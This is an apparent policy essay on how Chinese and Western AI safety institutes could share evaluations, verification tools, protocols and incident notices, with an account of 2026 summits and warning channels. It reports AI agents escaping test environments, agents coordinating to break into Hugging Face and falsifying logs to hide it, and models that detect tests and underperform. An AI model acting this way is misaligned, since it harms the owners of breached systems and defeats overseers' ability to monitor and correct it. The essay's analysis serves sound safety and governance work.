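Public hacking challenges would be a safe start for a Chinese and a Western laboratory. Tests for the catastrophic risks that both governments fear most are harder to share, which may make those risks the hardest to study together. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent or shut down a power grid shows which abilities experts consider dangerous and how to make a model display them.

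### What a weapons test gives away

Suppose a British institute gave a Chinese laboratory its complete test of whether AI models can help someone make chemical weapons. The questions would show which steps British experts think are hardest, and the answer key would explain how to get past them. Past scores would show which model is most useful to someone trying to make such a weapon.

The testing method could also be dangerous to share. Testers look for instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability, a process specialists call elicitation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and that some reasoning models now include this instruction. If testers found a similar trick while measuring how well a model hacks,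 anyone who learned it could make their own model better at hacking.

Even a test with no secrets in it can help a rival's developers track their progress. According to the article GCSP republished, some evaluations will probably stay classified while scientists standardise others for open international use, but the article doesn't specify which.

Secure computing environments that keep test data private may offer a partial technical remedy, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of them. In principle, one side could load its model into such a system and the other its test questions, and the system would release only the score. But the score is sensitive, and both governments would have to trust the hardware, which would be hard when they already argue over export controls and alleged back doors in chips.

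### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues published their analysis in April 2025. They observe that existing rules on foreign research partnerships mostly ask who the partner is, for example whether a university has military links, and rarely consider what is peculiar to a given technology. To fill this gap for AI safety, they describe four risks of working with a rival:

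- The work could advance what AI can do everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. To estimate how well AI could attack a country's networks, for example, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, such as hiding a back door in shared software.

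They then rate four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
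| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made. For example, a verifier might take a model and a dataset and check whether the developer trained the model on that dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what the training data was. The verifier learns little beyond whether the claim is true, so the work is unlikely to improve anyone's AI. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

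The risk ratings for verification are higher when it involves hardware. Designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors who count processors in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it. A partner could also plant a flaw in the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools as open-source software and paying people who find flaws.

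Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. They include company safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft. The main danger is that governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example from telecommunications, but call such abuse by Chinese actors the exception.

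Infrastructure ranges from testing software to shared computing clusters, and clusters cause most of the concern. A partner could use computers meant for safety research to build something harmful, though each side could also more easily notice what the other was doing on a shared system. Sharing testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect probably doesn't expose national secrets.

Evaluations get a moderate rating for secrecy, but that rating averages very different subjects. Bucknall and colleagues say that testing for false or biased content reveals little, while tests on CBRN weapons and hacking draw on specialist knowledge that partners could leak. A government deciding what to share needs a separate rating for each subject.

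They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't rule out the other two. Their ratings rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, and all 22 authors work at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might rate the same work differently. They also left out the specific benefits of each area, and protocols may be safe to share partly because some of them change very little.

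*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts the approach of Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers can collaborate with little to lose, such as certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It thus presents evaluations as somewhat more promising for collaboration than Bucknall and colleagues do.

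### How the events of 2026 change the ratings

Since April 2025, models have become good enough at hacking to alarm both governments, and some agents have escaped the environments testers had confined them to. The adjustments below are the author's own assessment.

The rating for harm during joint tests most needs revision. Bucknall and colleagues rated this risk minimal to moderate because a partner who misused a model would probably be noticed. But an agent that escapes can do harm even if both partners act in good faith. Suppose a jointly tested agent on a server in Shanghai broke into a hospital's network in Ohio. The American government would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and the best evidence would be in China. For agents that can hack, the risk now looks at least moderate. The partners should agree beforehand who can stop the test, and each should hold a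 live copy of the logs.

Methods for eliciting a model's hacking ability have also become more useful to attackers as models have improved. A technique that doubles a model's success rate on serious attacks helps an attacker little if the rate goes from 1% to 2%, but a lot if it goes from 40% to 80%. Sharing hacking evaluations therefore probably now carries more than a "minimal to moderate" risk of helping a rival, though the rating for tests of bias or invented facts needn't change.

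Shared computing clusters also look worse, because an agent that escaped containment inside one could reach both countries' work. Institutes can avoid this by running the same testing software on separate machines.

In verification, models that are better at hacking can help reviewers find a back door that a partner has planted, but they can also help an attacker exploit an accidental flaw. A more serious problem is that some models detect when they are being tested and perform below their ability, which undermines any check based on a model's behaviour. Checks on how much computing power a developer used avoid this problem, so they may now be the better subject for joint research.

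Protocols are as safe to share as they were before the escapes, and they are now more useful. The World Internet Conference study, which also appeared after the escapes, goes much further than sharing protocols. It suggests that cooperation could begin with agents, cyber and fraud-related misuse, critical systems and biosecurity, and that partners could jointly evaluate risks to critical infrastructure.

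These subjects are urgent, but a joint evaluation of a national power grid would show a rival where the grid is weak, which is the exposure Bucknall and colleagues warn about. Shared or cross-border infrastructure, which they also mention, would be a safer choice because both sides already know much of the system.

### What Britain and America should tell their allies

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers an easier case, sharing information within the Network. Nearly all the Network's members are American allies, so anything too sensitive to share with them is presumably too sensitive to share with China. Thurnherr also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

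Thurnherr sees three benefits in sharing. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also builds trust in Britain and the United States, which have privileged access to the leading developers. Other institutes can contribute sooner if they don't have to repeat work the British or Americans have already done.

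The main danger is leaks. Developers mostly give the institutes access voluntarily, and might stop if their secrets reached a competitor. A leak could also help a rival state catch up, or help a criminal misuse a model. Even test results could point either towards research they hadn't thought promising. Thurnherr also mentions smaller drawbacks, including the risk of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same work and nobody scrutinises it independently.

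Under Thurnherr's rule, the institutes should share information by default if sharing would bring some benefit, the information contains no company secrets, and a leak could not advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the information does contain company secrets, or a leak could have either of those effects, they should keep it from the Network, though they might give it to a single trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

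| Thurnherr's tier | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research findings; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results, once the model is public |
| "High Trust": keep from the Network for now | Test results from before a model's release, while it is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; model parameters and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

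The tier of a piece of information depends on its timing and detail as much as on its subject. A test result on an unreleased model moves from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" on the day the developer releases the model. Definitions of an incident belong in the lowest tier, while a full account of how hackers got into an AI company belongs in the highest, because other attackers could use it.

Many items in the "Gray Area" would move up a tier for China. Results on open-weight models are an exception, at least on harmless subjects, because a Chinese lab can run the same tests itself.

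### Six forms of joint work compared

The comparison below applies both papers to work between a Chinese institute and a British or American one. The judgements are the author's own.

| Form of joint work | What crosses the border | What a rival could gain | Agreement on priorities needed | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common risk terms | Definitions and severity scales | Influence over the wording, but almost no technical advantage | Little, unless a term triggers a duty | Yes; both countries took part in the 2024 interim international report on AI safety |
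| Evaluation methods | Rules for running, repeating and scoring tests | Better measurement, and elicitation tricks if the partners include them | Little | Among members of the Network, without China |
| Test results | Scores and logs for released models | Knowledge of weak safeguards and of which models are most capable | Some, to choose a subject | Among members of the Network, without China |
| Weapons-related test questions | Questions, answers and elicitation methods | Weapons knowledge and a target for training | Little, since both sides fear the danger | No public one between rivals |
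| Incident notices | Time, systems affected, type and severity of harm | Clues to unrepaired flaws and to what the sender can detect | Moderate, on what is serious enough to report | A US-China channel, agreed in September 2026 |
| Verification tools | Designs and code for checking claims | Knowledge of hardware, and a chance to plant a back door | Little to develop them, much more to use them | American-Soviet work on nuclear verification |

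Agreement on priorities is a poor guide to what rivals can share. The two sides probably agree more about nerve agents than about most other dangers, but questions about nerve agents are the last thing either should share. A short incident notice is fairly safe to send, even though they disagree more about which incidents are serious.

Common terms are the easiest place to start. Given the overlaps Siddiqui and colleagues found, rivals should find it easier to agree on a definition of an unreliable system than on one of a privacy violation. A rival might still try to bend a definition in its own favour, but negotiators can see such attempts in the text, so this risk is easier to manage than a hidden flaw in software.

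The partners should share methods for evaluating a model but not techniques for drawing out its dangerous abilities. Because rules for repeating tasks and checking grades apply to any subject, a Chinese laboratory and UK AISI could develop them together using harmless questions. Each could then apply the rules separately to questions it keeps secret.

Test results need more care. The World Internet Conference study recommends separating the harm a model could do in principle from the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. Results about the remaining risk may reveal a gap in the safeguards, so testers should give the developer time to close it before they publish. The study proposes starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and exploring mutual recognition of results only later. That order makes sense because a regulator that accepts a foreign test in place of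 its own also has to accept the pass mark, which depends on how much risk each government will tolerate.

Each side should keep its weapons questions secret. The two laboratories could instead compare their testing skills on a harmless subject, such as making textile dyes. If both tested the same ten models on the same dye questions and ranked them in nearly the same order, each would have some reason to trust the other's competence. They could then privately exchange a single sentence, for example that a certain open-weight model had crossed one side's threshold for chemical weapons, which would reveal far less than sharing the test. But a laboratory that tests models well on dyes can still ask the wrong questions about nerve agents, so the receiving side would have to run its own test before acting on the warning.

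An incident notice can also be short. The World Internet Conference study proposes common fields for describing the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. A useful notice might state that an agent left its test environment on Tuesday, reached two foreign company networks, copied nothing, and stopped after 40 minutes. The flaw that let the agent out can stay secret until engineers have repaired it. The study also proposes that partners share near misses, so that each side could learn about failures before anyone got hurt.

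Theft is the most awkward kind of incident to report. The article that GCSP republished would count the unauthorised removal of model parameters as a critical incident. If thieves copied an American model and the United States reported it, China would learn that a dangerous model might be circulating. It would also learn that the Americans had detected the theft, which would help the thieves if they worked for the Chinese government. The two sides would be wise to begin with accidents and leave theft out of the first version.

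Verification tools could eventually matter most, because they would let rivals check each other's promises. The World Internet Conference study describes three levels of verification: reviewing written commitments, observing how a system behaves, and technical checks. Technical checks include hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a tamper-resistant record about itself or the software it runs, and audits that confirm a claim without exposing private data. Engineers from both countries could develop such tools in the open without agreeing on which risks come first. Using the tools is harder, because the two governments would first have to agree on a commitment worth verifying.

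They would also need someone to do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, and proposes independent auditors as trusted intermediaries. This would reduce what a rival sees, but every auditor has staff and offices in some country, so Beijing and Washington would probably each reject a firm from the other's country. A mixed team or a firm from a third country might be more acceptable, though it would also become an attractive target for spies.

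### The nuclear security centre outside Beijing

China and the United States have worked together on a dangerous technology before. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that the two countries began scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s, and soon extended it to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. In 2016 they jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing.

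The subject suited rivals because nuclear security means keeping dangerous material away from thieves and terrorists. Better locks and alarms don't make either country's bombs more powerful. The closest parallel in AI may be protecting model parameters. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for this while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as they already do with cryptography.

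The parallel has limits. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, writes that the United States was then pre-eminent in all these fields, while China was a latecomer eager to learn. A country with an unchallenged lead risks less by teaching others, but few American officials feel that secure about AI. The likely thief also differs, since governments worry about terrorists stealing nuclear material, while an American AI company may worry mainly about the Chinese state stealing its model's parameters.

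The centre's later history is also discouraging. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security. Both still needed to guard their nuclear material, so a safe and useful subject was not enough to keep the governments talking.

Some contact has survived through a Track 2 dialogue between NTI and two Chinese organisations, which has met several times since 2018. In July 2026 it met at the same centre, where experts discussed new threats to nuclear security. Institutes planning joint work on AI could prepare for a similar break by publishing their methods as they go, so that both sides can still use them if officials stop meeting.

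### Safety research that also speeds up AI

Critics of joint work can object that safety methods make AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the models more helpful and therefore better products. Thurnherr argues more generally that safer systems are also more reliable, so nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capabilities research.

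A related worry is that safety makes deployment easier. An army that doesn't trust an AI agent to obey orders will keep it away from weapons. If a foreign laboratory supplies a method that makes the agent obey, the army may start using the agent, which would make the rival stronger even though the agent is no more capable than before.

Withholding safety research from a rival may be worse than sharing it, even if sharing strengthens the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI, and suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. A Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too, so the United States would benefit if a Chinese laboratory had better safeguards, even if those safeguards also improved the laboratory's products.

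The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods would fail that second condition, because a detailed explanation of how to train an obedient model also reveals a good deal about how to train a useful one.

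The objection is therefore strong against sharing training methods but much weaker against the forms of joint work compared above, none of which requires either side to reveal how it trains a model. A common definition of an incident won't make either side's AI more capable. Rules for scoring tests might help a little, but they are largely public already. The objection is somewhat stronger for tests of hacking, because a method for measuring an ability can also bring out that ability in a model.

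Laboratories can also publish safety research without getting anything in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that research by one country alone could make practices safer everywhere. A laboratory that finds a better way to stop agents from escaping could protect its own systems first and then publish the method. Publishing would make the laboratory a little safer from its rivals' accidents.

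## Whether Chinese and Western governments have channels that can carry joint work

A laboratory can publish a safety method without asking any foreign government, but warning another country about an escaped AI agent requires someone there to receive the warning. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, but two months later there was no public sign that either had used it. Other routes, through Singapore, Europe, the United Nations and meetings of scientists, have produced shared texts but no published joint test of a model by a Chinese and a Western institute.

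### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, and doesn't mention AI. According to the Asia Society paper, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the visit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, found no explicit mention of technology competition in either government's summary of the meeting. Both accounts can be right if China announced the dialogue separately from its summary of the meeting.

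In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that there would be any AI talks with China if it were ahead, and said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably expect to be given American rules rather than treated as an equal in the talks.

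China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Including AI in the trade talks put it before negotiators who meet regularly and have their leaders' attention. It also made the same people responsible for both tariffs and AI accidents.

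President Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists. The Chinese government's wording also appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

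| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term itself | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

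The last row is the only real contradiction. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported the White House's claim that Xi had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the term to mean artificial intelligence in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending an awkward notice could therefore argue that an escaped coding agent is not an "SI incident". Neither government has argued this, and one sentence in a shared glossary would rule it out. But two teams that couldn't publish the same name for their talks will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

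By late October the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of their next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. Besides exchanging testing practices, he expected the two countries to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, Sputnik reported.

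The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

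The American account came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule, that no *major* military operation should start without a person. A drone that chooses its own target during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second. Xi's published remark is about AI in general and doesn't mention the military.

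Trump added that the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). As of 20 November, the White House had still not published its own summary of the meeting (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons was stronger evidence of agreement because both governments affirmed it.

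It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held the separate session promised for November or whether the leaders' conversation took its place. This matters for joint work because two presidents can't compare methods for testing AI, even if they can agree that people should control it.

### How an incident notice would have to work

Stephen Wu, founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions about the channel are how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". A notice from one government to the other depends on five steps, and a failure at any of them would stop the notice or make it useless.

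1. The company whose system caused the incident tells its own government.
2. An official decides whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. Technical staff on both sides, who already know how to reach each other, take over.
4. The sender writes a message that the receiver can partly check.
5. Both sides protect what the message contains.

The first step, getting AI developers to report accidents to their own government, is weak in both countries. No US federal law requires it. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, but it counts loss of control as such an incident only if someone is injured or killed. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. A company that runs a network generally has four hours to report a serious incident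 on it, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These rules mainly help when a Chinese network is attacked, and do less to make a Chinese AI company report that its own agent has broken into a network abroad.

For the second step, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or something as critical, both leaders should hear about it quickly. Her distinction is sensible, but often only the sender can make it, because an accident and an attack may look the same from inside the victim's network.

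### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack. VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions.

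OpenAI's technical report on the attack dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

Both companies are American, so the US government would not have had to notify China if only cross-border incidents required notice. It would have had to do so under the broader trigger that Paul Triolo expects, which is unauthorised access to websites in either country. China would have had a legitimate interest in being told, since Chinese developers distribute their open-weight models through Hugging Face. An agent able to change files there could have tampered with a Chinese model before thousands of people downloaded it.

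If the same agents had entered the network of a port in Ningbo, the port's operator would have told the Chinese authorities within hours, who would have found hundreds of intruders working together and covering their tracks. The US government couldn't have sent a truthful explanation before 20 July, because OpenAI itself didn't know until then. For a week after the attack ended, Chinese officials would have had to decide without American help whether a foreign state had attacked the port.

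The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, because a warning will be slow to come if the side at fault hasn't noticed its mistake. On 13 July, a Chinese official could have asked whether the intruders came from the United States, and an American official could have put the question to the few companies able to run so many agents at once. If the companies had answered, that might have cut the delay from a week to a day or two.

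The American notice could then have been brief. It might have stated that an American company's agents entered the port's network between 11 and 13 July during a test, that nobody had ordered them to, and that the company had contained them. It should also have listed the internet addresses the agents used, so that the port could check its own records to confirm that the notice described the right intruders. It could have left out the flaw that let the agents escape.

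Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An outside investigation would help, but METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended, and governments in a crisis would have to respond sooner. In the first days, the receiver would have to rely on the sender's track record. Routine notices about small incidents are therefore useful practice, because an official has some reason to believe a sender whose earlier notices were accurate.

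The Australian case is closer to what the channel is for. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal without any government ordering it. Australia and the United States are allies with long-established intelligence ties, so neither was likely to suspect the other of an attack, but China and the United States can't assume the same of each other.

The rules also have to specify who must report. UK AISI was running the Chinese model Kimi K3 when it got out of its test environment in August, and the model's developer may have known nothing about the escape. Whoever operates the system should therefore have to report. This is the only workable rule for open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor the copies that other people run.

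### Who could staff the channel

VOA also reports Triolo's view that the function would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the obvious candidate on the American side. The Asia Society paper says that CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, and that any serious effort to engage China on the subject must include it.

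CAISI has three handicaps. It works with companies by agreement, so it can't require them to report accidents. Its budget is small for a body that would have to respond at any hour. It has also published critical assessments of Chinese models, which the Asia Society paper says makes it politically awkward as a diplomatic partner. Those assessments matter less for incident notices than for joint tests, since a Chinese official who distrusts CAISI's view of DeepSeek can still check the internet addresses listed in a notice.

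CnAISDA is a weaker candidate on the Chinese side. Its members include capable testers, but it is a network without clear authority, so it can't question a company or alert a minister. The Asia Society paper expresses hope that the dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them real powers. The Beijing Academy of AI is a possible partner, but working with it is legally complicated because the US government put it on its export blacklist in 2025.

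The foreign ministry has experience passing messages but lacks its own technical capacity. The cyberspace regulator seems better placed. It already oversees generative AI services, and it works with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which helped write TC260's framework. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, supervises the regulator through a party commission, and the Asia Society paper predicts that the regulator's threat assessments will reach the top leadership quickly.

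CNCERT and the American cybersecurity agency CISA both handle computer emergencies, and most AI incidents so far have been break-ins, so the two may make a better first pair than CnAISDA and CAISI. CAISI and the Chinese laboratories could advise them on why a model behaved as it did. This pairing would work less well if the first serious incident involved biology.

Earlier hotlines show that a government can agree to a line and still not answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A working-level technical contact has an advantage over a line between ministers because answering it makes no political statement.

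### Chips, copied models and a shrinking lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, including those they rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still met and, in the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. This is modest evidence that the dialogue can continue despite a new export control, at least when both presidents want to meet.

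Disputes over other issues could interrupt the AI dialogue. China has broken off talks on catastrophic risks for this reason before, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is also attached to the trade negotiations, where the next dispute over chips will probably begin. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules, so a Chinese delegation might meet CAISI's testers in the same week that another part of the department cuts off Chinese companies' access to computing power.

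The second pressure is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, which makes any Chinese request for access suspect. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access to it, and the Asia Society paper notes that US officials can easily hear this as a demand for American technology. The suspicion is a good reason not to trade access to unreleased models, but it does not apply to incident notices, which contain no model answers.

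If Bessent meant what he said in May, American willingness to talk depends on a lead in AI that seems to be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 15% on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Benchmark scores measure a technological lead only roughly, but American officials who think the lead is vanishing may see less reason to talk, just when more Chinese systems become capable of causing a serious accident.

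After Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. A government that expects danger only from the other side's AI will be slow to look for accidents caused by its own AI, which are the ones it would have to report.

### The other routes

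Chinese and Western institutions can also work together outside the talks between Washington and Beijing, which get most of the attention. These other channels have lasted longer and involve less political risk, but they produce fewer binding commitments.

| Route | What it has produced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and China | China's signature at Bletchley; a governance study led from Beijing and Cambridge | No published joint test |
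| Europe and China | Official talks on digital policy; a French-Chinese declaration on AI | General wording |
| Singapore | A shared list of research priorities | No commitment to do the research |
| International AI Safety Report | A common summary of the evidence | Summarises research, doesn't test models |
| United Nations | Resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Too broad for technical work |
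| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese proposal with a planned seat in Shanghai | No record of technical work |
| Track 2 dialogues | Agreed "red lines" and personal trust | No authority |

Britain has practical reasons for contact with Chinese developers. UK AISI tests models of any origin, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses UK AISI's software. If the British institute finds a flaw in a Chinese model, somebody has to tell the developer. Setting up a standing arrangement for such reports would be useful joint work, and it wouldn't require the two governments to agree on how to rank risks.

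The European Union is the only Western government that legally requires Chinese developers to report serious AI incidents. Under the AI Act, any company that offers one of the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must report such incidents to the AI Office, wherever the company is based. News of an accident with a Chinese model could therefore reach Brussels without a diplomatic agreement. However, this depends on the company complying, and the Act does not require the EU to share information with China in return. Older diplomatic contacts have produced less. The EU and China discussed AI at a high-level digital dialogue in September 2023, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024.

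Singapore is the most useful meeting place for scientists. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials, including Chinese and Americans, met there and wrote the first Singapore Consensus. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Neither that text nor the 2026 edition assigns the work to anyone. But a Chinese and a Western laboratory proposing a joint project can defend it more easily at home by citing a text that Chinese and American scientists have already endorsed.

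The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has given both sides a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to its advisory panel. A neutral group of scientists could similarly collect public accounts of AI accidents and describe each one in the same terms, without waiting for governments to share anything.

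At the United Nations in 2024, China supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue on AI. Such resolutions show that the two governments can accept each other's wording when doing so requires little of them. Unlike talks between the two powers, the UN process also includes every other member country. But an assembly of more than 190 governments is poorly suited to detailed technical work such as comparing test logs.

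China has promoted its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, since July 2025, and Xi advocated it in person at that year's APEC summit. According to the Asia Society paper, Beijing's effort to channel AI governance through such bodies is likely to affect any talks with Washington. The organization may be valuable to developing countries that want training and equipment. Western testing institutes have less reason to join, at least until it has a technical programme they can judge.

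Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts without official authority. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part informally. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Chinese and Western scientists met there in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks by itself, or deceive its makers. Eighteen months later, version 2.0 of TC260's official framework covered several of the same dangers. The scientists may have influenced it, but the overlap doesn't prove that, since Chinese officials were reading the same research.

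The main obstacle for these channels may be on the American side. According to the Asia Society paper, US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at conferences that both attended. Concordia AI, which the paper calls the most active Track 2 connector, can introduce people, but only if American officials are willing to meet. This would be among the cheapest problems to fix. Sending two CAISI engineers to a workshop in Singapore would cost a few thousand dollars in travel and would not oblige the US government to act on anything they heard there.

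Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that "it matters a lot to have the official dialogue", because Chinese institutions need a sign of approval from the top before they engage. If he is right, unofficial (Track 2) talks can prepare the agenda and the participants, but a Chinese laboratory will probably wait for Beijing's permission before it shares test logs with a Western one. The official dialogue agreed in September could therefore matter more as a sign of that permission than for what officials discuss in it.

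### Signs that a channel works

Specialists set modest goals before Shenzhen. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit", and VOA reported that even an exchange about recent incidents would count as a success. At a Brookings event in October, Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides first discuss incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. China Daily reported that he also proposed technical exchanges on building test environments that can contain an agent, and on models that behave differently when they detect a test.

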